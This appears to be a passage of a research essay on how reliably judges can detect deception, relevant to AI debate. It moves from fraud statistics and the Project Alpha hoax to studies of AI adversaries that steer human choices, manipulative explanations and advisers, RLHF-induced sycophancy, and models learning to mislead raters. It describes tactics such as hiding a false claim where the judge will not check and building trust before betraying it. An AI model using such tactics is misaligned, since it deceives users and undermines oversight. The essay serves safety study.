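Americans reported losing about \$16 billion to fraud in 2025, a record and about 25 percent more than in 2024, according to the country's consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026). Impostors took \$3.5 billion of this. Maurer's victims were trying to get rich, but in some of the costliest impostor cases people moved their money to protect it, after receiving a false security alert, often in a bank's name.

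The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of nearly \$21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost \$21 Billion in 2025*. The FTC's database also includes reports from other government agencies, so adding the FBI and FTC totals could count some losses twice.

People aged 60 and over reported \$7.7 billion of the FBI's total. AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans, puts the rise in their losses since 2024 at about 60 percent, while HSToday puts it at 37 percent. The age group's share of all losses is also 37 percent, so HSToday may have confused the two figures. People in their 30s and 40s reported \$4.6 billion. Older people may have more savings to lose, so their larger losses don't show that they are easier to deceive.

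Most fraud victims never report the crime. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) cites law enforcement agencies' belief that only 2 to 6.7 percent do, so the true number of victims could be 15 to 50 times the reported number. It also cites an FTC estimate that Americans lost \$196 billion in a single year, compared with \$12.5 billion in reported losses for 2024. Even a perfect correction for underreporting would miss victims who still don't know they were cheated.

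There is little recent evidence on whether education protects people from scams. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* mentions a survey in which younger, affluent and college-educated consumers had the highest exposure to scams. This doesn't support the idea that only uneducated people encounter scams, but swindlers have good reason to approach people with money, and the survey doesn't show how a degree affects the outcome once they make contact. Nearly two-thirds of victims in the survey sent money within 24 hours, which fits the time principle.

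Fraud totals are a poor guide to how easily a debater could fool a particular judge, because swindlers can approach many people, while a debater has to persuade whichever judge is there. If one message in 10,000 succeeds, someone who sends a million messages will find about 100 victims, even though each recipient is almost certain to resist.

### Project Alpha

Some deceivers have had to fool a particular expert. In 1979 the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell gave Washington University in St. Louis \$500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic powers, with the physicist Peter Phillips as director. Two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, separately volunteered as subjects and claimed that they could bend metal with their minds. Both were working with James Randi, a well-known magician and debunker of psychics, who called the hoax Project Alpha.

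The CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983) reprints a *Washington Post* article that explains several of their methods. In one test, the researchers stapled pictures inside envelopes and left Edwards alone with them to "concentrate". He took out the staples, looked at the pictures, and put the staples back. In one trial he lost a staple, so he asked to feel the envelope again and tore it open before anyone could notice the staple was missing. The researchers scored that trial as a success.

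Another test used a metal rod in a plastic mould that let subjects touch the rod but not bend it. The magicians bent the rod before it went into the mould, held it at an angle that made it look straight, and slowly turned it to reveal the bend. They often didn't need to bend the spoons at all. The researchers measured each spoon before and after a session but identified it only by a paper tag on a loop of string, so swapping two tags made the spoons appear to have changed shape.

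In each of these tests, the magicians used a method the researchers had not guarded against. The mould prevented force during the test but not before it, and accurate measurements did not help because the tags could be moved.

Randi had warned the laboratory about such gaps early on, in a letter listing precautions such as marking objects permanently, using one at a time and never letting a subject change the procedure. He sent 22 letters in all, and some warned about the two young men's tricks and suggested ways to catch them. Phillips reportedly distrusted him as a showman who was hostile to psychics. At one point Phillips was "80 percent sure" that the powers were real.

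Randi's advice was less consistent than this suggests. Stanley Krippner, who was president of the Parapsychological Association when the hoax came out, discusses the correspondence in his review *The Project Alpha Papers* (2016). In one letter, Randi recommended starting with loose controls and tightening them gradually, which is roughly what the laboratory did.

The researchers also explained away good clues. The magicians once climbed through a laboratory window at night and left signs of "psychic" activity for the staff to find. According to Krippner, the possibility of a break-in came up, but Phillips didn't mention it to his staff because he saw no motive for such a prank. In February 1982 Krippner and a colleague visited and concluded that the magicians were part of a hoax, partly because one of them had mimed using an invisible thread. A staff member replied that this was habitual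 playacting. Another pointed out that some earlier psychics had cheated and had real powers as well, a belief that would allow staff to dismiss almost any evidence of cheating.

At a convention in August 1981, Phillips showed a film of the pair and a film of fake metal-bending that he had requested from Randi. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who was there, wrote in the journal Zetetic Scholar that other parapsychologists were openly hostile and asked how the two films differed. Phillips then tightened the controls, and the pair's apparent powers vanished. The laboratory stopped testing them in 1982, before Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983.

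### The researchers' side

Phillips (2015), in *The Project Alpha Papers*, the online archive that Krippner reviewed, objects that most accounts leave out how the project ended. The early sessions were exploratory, and he had told the convention that the film did not show proven powers. Once he took Randi's advice, his team ran experiments free of fraud and found no sign of such powers. On this view, the laboratory made a mistake and corrected it, as scientists should. This is partly fair, but the correction took about two years and outside help. Phillips added cautious words such as "apparently" to his 1981 report only after he had discussed the results with Randi and heard a rumour that the pair were tricksters.

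Truzzi also objects to using lies to expose honest people to public ridicule. He adds that hosting the two cost the laboratory a reported \$10,000, and that a psychologist who interfered with a colleague's research in this way might have faced expulsion from the American Psychological Association. The person most thoroughly fooled was a psychiatrist, Berthold Schwarz, who hoped that Shaw could help his seriously ill daughter. Schwarz said that Shaw had encouraged this hope, which Shaw denied.

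Project Alpha had no comparison group, and Randi never published a full account of how the pair produced their effects. Truzzi also thought Randi had exaggerated how many researchers it fooled, since most of the parapsychologists at the convention were not taken in. We know about the hoax only because the deceivers always meant to confess. It is good evidence that trained scientists can miss simple tricks for a long time, but it doesn't show how common such failures are.

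Related cases suggest that the right kind of expertise helps. When a man in Scotland seemed to have bent metal inside a sealed cube, researchers there saw no sign of tampering. Randi examined the cube and found that someone had taken it apart and put it back together. The man never succeeded with objects that Randi had secured.

Yet Randi's expertise did not keep him from being fooled. In 1983 Dennis Stillings, who ran a small psychic research group, printed a fake newsletter announcing a \$217,000 fund for such research and posted copies to Shaw and Edwards. Randi then gave the fund a mocking public award, raising the sum to \$250,000 and naming a real company as the donor, though the newsletter had named none. He could easily have checked the story, but it fitted what he already thought of psychic researchers.

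### How a judge of written arguments compares

A judge reading a debate would not face several of the conditions that swindlers rely on. The judge normally has no savings at risk and shares no guilty secret with a debater. The rules can allow plenty of time and let the judge talk to other people, whereas a con man kept his victim away from anyone who might object. And if the debaters can't alter the transcript, they have no equivalent of swapping tags or climbing through a window.

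Project Alpha is a reason not to rely too heavily on these differences. Phillips had colleagues, repeated warnings and no prospect of quick profit, yet the tricks fooled him for about two years. He had a different stake in the results, because he ran a laboratory set up to look for psychic powers. A judge may have no preferred answer to most questions, but the designers of a debate will usually hope that their method works, and may explain away signs that it doesn't.

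Other features of the big store could also work in writing. A debater could invoke an authority, or cite several sources that all repeat the same mistaken claim, which would have much the same effect as a room full of accomplices. It could also imitate the convincer by being right about everything the judge is likely to check. If one of its ten claims is false and the judge checks three at random, the judge has a 30 percent chance of finding the false one. But if the debater can predict which three the judge will check, it can put the false claim among the other seven, and the judge will miss it.

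Unlike the long con, a debate also has an opponent who can warn the judge. Randi played a similar role for the laboratory, but his letters show that accurate warnings can fail when the listener distrusts their source. A judge has even more reason to discount warnings from an opponent who gains by making them. Phillips changed his methods after seeing Randi's film, in which ordinary trickery produced the same effects. An opponent in a debate could likewise use the suspect form of argument to "prove" something the judge knows to be false.

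## Systems that learn a person's choices and steer them

A program that could predict people's choices could use its predictions, rather than live people, to practise steering those choices, much as the image experiments used networks in place of human vision. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a program and tested it on new people in three simple games.

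### A game with two buttons

The first game comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A participant chooses between two buttons 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. The designer of the game picks one button as the target and tries to make the participant prefer it. The obvious method, putting all the rewards on the target, is against the rules, because each button must carry a reward on exactly 25 trials. The designer can only decide when the rewards fall, and there are

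$$\binom{100}{25}^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{46}$$

ways to do that. Nobody could try more than a tiny share of them on people, so a designer needs some way to predict how people will respond.

Dezfouli and colleagues began by training a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier events, on the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. After each trial the network updates its memory using the person's last choice and whether it paid. From this memory it computes a probability $\pi_t(a)$ for each possible next choice $a$. Training minimizes

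$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^{n}_t(a^{n}_t),$$

where $a^{n}_t$ is what person $n$ actually chose on trial $t$. The sum is small when the network gave high probability to the choices people made. The memory could be very simple: for this game Dezfouli and colleagues found that ten numbers worked best among the sizes they tried.

They then froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, to play against it using reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. Before each trial, the adversary received the network's memory and predictions, the trial number, and the number of rewards already placed on each button. It then put a reward on one button, both or neither, and scored a point whenever the network chose the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than anyone could run with real people.

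Finally, 157 new people played against the trained adversary. The network now followed each person's choices instead of making its own, and the adversary used the network's updated memory to place the next rewards.

The new participants chose the target on 70 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from buttons with equal rewards ($p < 0.001$). In simulations the surrogate network chose it on 76.4 percent, so the effect in people was about three quarters as large. Much less of the effect transferred to people in the paired image tests. The surrogate here was trained on people's choices in the same game, which probably helped, although the two tasks are too different for a close comparison.

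### How timing alone changes choices

Participants never find out what the other button would have paid. A reward on that button has no effect on them if it falls on a trial when they press the target. Let $p_t$ be the probability that someone presses the target on trial $t$, and let $T$ and $O$ be the sets of 25 trials on which the target and the other button carry a reward. On average the person finds

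$$\sum_{t \in T} p_t \ \text{ rewards on the target and } \ \sum_{t \in O} (1 - p_t) \ \text{ on the other button.}$$

Suppose someone presses the target 95 percent of the time in one half of the game and 65 percent in the other half, for 80 presses in all. If the target's rewards are spread evenly, the person finds 20 of them, or one for every 4 presses. If all 25 of the other button's rewards fall in the half when the person almost never presses it, the person finds only about one reward in 20 presses. The target seems several times better, although both buttons carried the same number of rewards.

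The adversary learned tactics like these by itself. In simulations, it rewarded the target often at first, then less often to save some rewards for later. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other button's rewards. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other button and getting no reward, so the adversary placed the other button's rewards on the trials when they returned.

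A participant who concludes that the target gives better rewards has reasoned sensibly from the rewards they saw, but has mistakenly treated them as a fair sample. The dishonest program in the digit game misled its judge in a similar way, by showing it real but carefully chosen pixels.

The tactics depended on the surrogate. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against simulated players that used Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards. Such a player keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each button is worth and, after each reward $r$ (1 or 0), moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it received:

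$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

This adversary got Q-learning players to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time, but it got the network trained on people to do so only 58.1 percent of the time. The adversary trained on human data did about as poorly against Q-learning players, at 55.2 percent. People evidently don't learn quite as the simple Q-learning formula describes. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also question the assumption that a few running estimates can summarize someone's past rewards.

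### A hunch that worked as well

The competition compared schedules based on mathematical models of choice with those based on psychological principles. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that the mathematical approach worked best. According to Technion UK (2025), more than 3,000 people took part, and the winning schedule used a model of choice called CATIE.

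That comparison seems to have covered only schedules fixed in advance. The competition also accepted rules that reacted to each choice, and one of these was the most effective entry overall. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, based it on a guess that people are drawn to regularity. Their rule placed rewards on the target in an easily followed pattern and stopped the pattern when the participant tried the other button. The 262 people tested with it chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, about 5 points more than with the best fixed schedule.

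This is almost exactly what the learned adversary achieved in the same game, though nobody compared the two directly. But the learned adversary needs no psychological insight, so researchers can apply the same method to another game by collecting new records and training again.

Among people playing against the hand-written rule, those who favored one button also won fewer rewards, 24.6 on average compared with 28 for those who divided their choices fairly evenly. Overall, people playing against this rule won no more on average than they would have by pressing at random.

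### Slips of attention and misplaced trust

The second game that Dezfouli and colleagues used tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for all but one type, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It had no data on how each participant was doing, so everyone's sequence came from the same general plan.

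The researchers trained the network on 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. Errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7 per person over 350 trials ($p < 0.001$), a fairly large relative increase but only about two more errors each. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people make more mistakes, but it didn't bunch them together, probably because people would then have had to stay alert for only a short time.

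The third game involves trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends some to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee chooses how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on the choices of 232 investors whose trustee repaid at random. They then trained two adversaries to play the trustee, one to maximize its own earnings and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

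The selfish adversary played against 209 new people and earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to three quarters of the tripled amount to encourage them to invest more. Swindlers running a long con used the convincer in the same way, but nobody had programmed this tactic into the adversary.

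The fair adversary played 155 people and left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either of the other two trustees. The arithmetic explains why this was hard. If the investor sends $I$ units and gets back a fraction $f$ of the tripled amount, the investor ends the round with $20 - I + 3If$ and the trustee with $3I(1-f)$. These are equal when

$$f = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{10}{3I}.$$

To make the round fair, the trustee should return a third when the investment is 10 units. When it is below 5 units, the fraction returned, $f$, would have to be negative, so no repayment can make the round fair. The adversary therefore had to build trust with generous early repayments before it could balance the totals. The same method of steering people can be harmful or helpful, depending on what the designer rewards.

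### Explanations chosen for their effect

Later experiments have tested whether explanations can steer decisions that involve more reasoning than button presses. In Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), an AI system advised people on one of four tasks: judging whether someone earned over \$50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. Each recommendation came with scores showing how much each fact or word supposedly contributed to it.

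Li and Yin trained models on the decisions of 272 people, and these models predicted new decisions with 65 to 79 percent accuracy. The researchers then used the models as stand-ins for people to choose explanations expected to push people into treating two groups differently, for example by predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They did not change the recommendations being explained. Another 310 people saw the altered explanations, and about 600 saw explanations from two standard methods.

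Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing the groups' false positive rates and their false negative rates. They report that altered explanations made decisions significantly more unfair on the income, reoffending and bias tasks, but on only one of the two measures for each task. The result for the toxicity task was borderline. This is good evidence that a learned model can steer decisions through explanations, though the effect varied by task and measure.

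The researchers also used the surrogates to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. People's accuracy improved on three tasks but not on the toxicity task, where they were already right more than 80 percent of the time.

Misleading explanations can work without a model of the user. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 exam questions, each with an AI system's answer and a written explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

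People said they had relied on the explanation for about 65 percent of questions. On those questions, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Misleading explanations were most effective when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals were generally less effective.

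The near-equal ratings make people look more helpless than they were. Someone who spotted an error from their own knowledge would probably not say they had relied on the explanation, so the comparison leaves out many of the cases where people caught the mistake. The ratings also measured trust rather than decisions. Still, the result is concerning for judges who have to rely on explanations because they know less than the system that writes them.

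### Advisers that work against the people they advise

An adviser that always gives bad advice soon loses its influence, so a hostile one has to choose when to mislead. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 25 teams of three students, who answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever had answered correctly.

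For ten rounds the assistant was honest and right 75 percent of the time. In the other 15, it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to give a wrong answer. Scores fell significantly for the 13 teams whose assistant used a neural network as the model ($p < 0.01$), but the fall for the 12 teams whose assistant used a simpler psychological model could have been due to chance ($p = 0.12$). The more accurate model did more damage, as in the button game. But each team's scores were compared with its own scores in the honest rounds, so some of the fall may have come from the assistant being wrong more often.

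When Musaffar and colleagues gave several language models the teams' records and had them divide the points in the students' place, the attack significantly reduced the models' scores too.

A simple instruction can also make an AI adviser work against its user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary purchases or emotional problems with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

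One version of the adviser tried to help. Another had the hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Topic | Adviser | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Participants who mentioned a hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Purchases | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
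| Purchases | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems | Helpful | 12.8% | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| Emotional problems | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Emotional problems | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 62.3 percent with the hidden aim and 35.8 percent with the helpful adviser.)

The list of tactics made no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. The adviser without the list may still have used tactics, since it was instructed to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, and it had the results of a short personality test. GPT-4o had probably also learned a good deal about persuasion from its training text. The result suggests that someone may be able to misuse such a system without knowing any psychology.

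The participants had nothing at stake, and the products had no brand names to look up. The researchers also decided which option was best. The best option is fairly clear when a purchase exceeds the stated budget, but more debatable when someone is deciding how to deal with a critical boss.

### Whether participants noticed

Dezfouli and colleagues rely on simulations for their claim that the adversary used up rewards without people noticing. They don't report asking anyone whether the games seemed rigged. In the button game, people had little to notice because the missed rewards never appeared on the screen.

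Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect the altered explanations, because they rated them about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as ordinary ones. But each person saw only one kind of explanation, and nobody told them that some might be manipulated. The similar ratings show that the altered explanations didn't seem worse, but they don't show that a suspicious reader could not have picked them out.

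Some participants in the trial by Sabour and colleagues did notice the adviser's hidden motives. The researchers didn't ask about these, so the table includes only people who raised the subject themselves, and others may have had doubts they didn't mention. For purchases, more people noticed when the adviser had the list of tactics, which would be a reason for a manipulator to leave it out. Even so, at least three quarters of participants in every group with a manipulative adviser called the adviser helpful.

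The trivia teams noticed most clearly. They gave fewer and fewer points to answers from the assistant that used the neural network, though Musaffar and colleagues judge that this came too late to prevent much of the harm. The teams learned the right answer after every round, which would not be possible for someone judging questions beyond human expertise.

### From small games to reasoned judgment

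*A new study shows AI can learn to manipulate human behaviour* (Hawkes, 2021) quotes Dezfouli as calling the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The games give only limited support for the second description. A reward in the button game was worth one cent, and participants had nothing to consider except which button seemed to pay, so a small influence could decide their choice, as with the altered photographs.

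Effects this large may not occur outside such settings. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their large effect with an analysis of published research on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a different default. That analysis found almost no average effect after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

A surrogate for a judge of arguments would also be much harder to build. The adversary in the button game had only four options on each trial, whereas a search through possible arguments would soon reach ones unlike any in the recorded judgments. Dezfouli and colleagues recognize this problem and kept their networks small to reduce it. They also suggest testing the results on people, adding the new data, retraining and repeating the process. This should work for a debater too, but more slowly, because a judge gives only one verdict per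 debate, while a player in the button game makes 100 choices in one session.

People may also change their behaviour once they know that someone is trying to steer them. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) discusses the Lucas critique, a version of this problem from economics in which rules learned from people's past behaviour may fail after a policy change because people adapt to it. A judge who learned that debaters were exploiting a fondness for citations could start checking the citations, and the surrogate would then be out of date.

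None of these experiments included an opponent, so they are better evidence about lone advisers than about debate. An opponent in the button game could tell the participant what reward the other button would have given. In the study by Li and Yin, an opponent could show the original explanation next to the altered one. Both remedies work only if the opponent can see what the manipulator hid.

Surrogates that can respond to text already exist. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* describes models that read a situation in ordinary language and predict, quickly and cheaply, how people will choose between the options. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes a related practice, in which researchers give a language model a short description of a person and have it answer as that person would. It treats the realism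 of these answers as an open question. A direct test of arguments would follow the three stages of the button game: train a surrogate on judges' verdicts, search for arguments that make it choose wrong answers, and show those arguments to new judges who have plenty of time. AI companies already do something like the first two stages when they train language models on human ratings, though they aim to make the models more helpful.

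## Models trained on human approval

Training a language model on human ratings rewards answers that raters wrongly think are good just as much as answers that are good, even though the companies doing the training are not looking for ways to fool raters.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and acts as a surrogate for them by scoring every answer. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Random mistakes by raters mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the reward model learns the mistakes that most raters share along with their other preferences.

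### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this for one kind of mistake. A user states a false belief, and the model can endorse it or correct it. In a simplified version of their model, every endorsement earns one reward and every correction another. If raters prefer the endorsement in a share $q$ of comparisons, training changes the odds of an endorsement to

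$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how far training may push the model away from its starting point in pursuit of reward.

Suppose the original model endorses a false belief 20 percent of the time and raters prefer the endorsement 55 percent of the time. With $\beta = 10$, the trained model endorses it 65 percent of the time. If raters preferred the endorsement only 45 percent of the time, the same training would cut endorsements to about 3 percent. A slight preference among raters can therefore greatly change the model's behavior in either direction.

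Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score answers to factual questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers, as in the earlier selection calculation, made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. This supports the account of how training amplifies a bias, but no people took part, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from raters and how much from the reward models' own limits.

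### Whether raters prefer flattery

Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed evidence that ratings encourage it, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a training set and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

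Sharma and colleagues then ran a harder test with 266 common misconceptions. They had a model write convincing answers that agreed with each misconception, and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096. Raters without internet access compared these with answers that explained the error. They usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 assistant, scored the answer that agreed higher for almost half of the hardest misconceptions. Because the researchers asked for misleading answers, the experiment shows that raters can be misled, but not that training on their approval would produce such answers unprompted.

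Two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three forms measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

A larger analysis by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), narrows the claim further. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not flattery. Across three collections of human ratings, they used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Most comparisons in two of the collections were ties, with both answers equally agreeable, and ties were the most common result in the third. Excluding ties, raters picked the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in two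 collections and 52 percent in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

The collections differed most on claims that called for correction. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Paid annotators in five countries, whose ratings were collected to capture diverse values, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2 points. So a bias towards flattery seems to depend on who does the rating and what they think their job is, both of which a developer can change.

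Replacing the raters with an AI grader doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values likely to reward flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model with graders told to stress them. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose graders played those values down. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing a profile of the user before the question, with no further training, caused a larger increase of 7 points on average across 14 models.

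### Wrong answers that got past raters

Flattery is easy to recognize once someone points it out. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) tested whether training on human approval also makes ordinary errors harder to catch. It used two tasks with settled answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

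The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and once with a reward model trained to predict general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They based this rule on a pilot study in which people checked programs with two or three simple tests.

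Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. The 35 reading raters could see the passage and had three minutes. The 10 programming raters, all students with experience in the language, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise |
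|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in Wen and colleagues' abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60 percent more wrong answers than before. They also approved of the trained models' answers more often overall, by 6 to 14 points, although the models were hardly more accurate, and were slightly less accurate on one version of the reading task.

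Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The trained reading model still invented quotations and statistics, as the untrained one did, but the inventions were now consistent with its answer, and it no longer contradicted itself partway through. Programs written by the trained model were harder to read, so raters relied more on testing them. One faulty program passed all four of its rater's tests, leaving the rater fully confident in it, but failed nearly three quarters of the complete test set.

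As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The misleading answers therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits affect how far these results apply to careful judges. Raters had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes roughly a quarter of an hour. The programming raters usually finished with some time left, but there were only ten of them, and the increase in their errors was barely significant ($p = 0.049$). The programming rule also built in the raters' known weakness by rewarding the model for passing simple tests. It is not surprising that the model learned to pass them, though the researchers had not planned for unreadable code.

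### Missing text in the reading experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a product of standard training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that claim after examining the code and rerunning part of the work. They first published their objections in an online post in December 2025.

The main problem they found is that the reward models were given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. The passage is also missing from the list of training inputs in Wen and colleagues' own appendix, and the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

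The model being trained saw little of the passage either, because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 89 percent of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained on such passages can't learn to be right more often, so it can increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

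The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one experiment, the reading task with general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could take in long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy, which had slipped as reward rose in the original set-up, now rose along with reward, from below 50 percent to about 70 percent.

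They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up doesn't fully support that. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The new model or the new instructions must also have made a difference, and either way the original result looks fragile.

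Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human raters, so the most important question, whether the corrected model's errors were harder to catch, remains unanswered. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose its accuracy rises from 50 to 70 percent, while raters' acceptance of its wrong answers rises from 47 to 70 percent. The share of all answers that are wrong and accepted would fall only from 23.5 to 21 percent.

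The critics think it is clear in theory that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they argue that we can learn little from this experiment about how often the incentive leads models to mislead when developers train them on paid raters' judgments in the usual way.

Wen and colleagues reply in the same online post that they left out the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that cutting inputs is common where computing power is limited. They also stress that they never prompted or directly rewarded deception. On the first point, Chandna and colleagues respond that judges in the earlier debate experiments also couldn't read the story, but at least had a program that verified quotations.

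The critics are more convincing on whether the training was standard, since a developer who noticed that a reward model had no access to the text it was grading would normally fix it. But the fault was not an instruction to deceive, as the reply correctly points out, and the critique does not affect the raters' verdicts. Arguments tuned on a surrogate that could not check them also worked on people who had the passage but too little time to use it. This is a case of transfer, and a judge who lacks the expertise to check a debater's claims would be in a similar position.

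### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The users rating the answers were also the ones being flattered. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is strongest in such cases, though they haven't tested this.

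OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead because users approved. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The problem was clear by 27 April, and the company began restoring the old version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

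This is a company's account of its own mistake, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. It changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward. Still, it had little reason to falsely report that its own tests had failed.

### Whether training has found exploits that nobody planned

The GPT-4o update is good evidence that training on approval can make a model exploit a human weakness even when its developers want something else. The company also relied on users' approval to decide whether the update was an improvement, so the same weakness affected that check. But flattery was a known failing that researchers had measured two years earlier, and it was obvious enough for the company to act within three days. Liking a flattering answer is also different from misjudging a question that has a settled answer.

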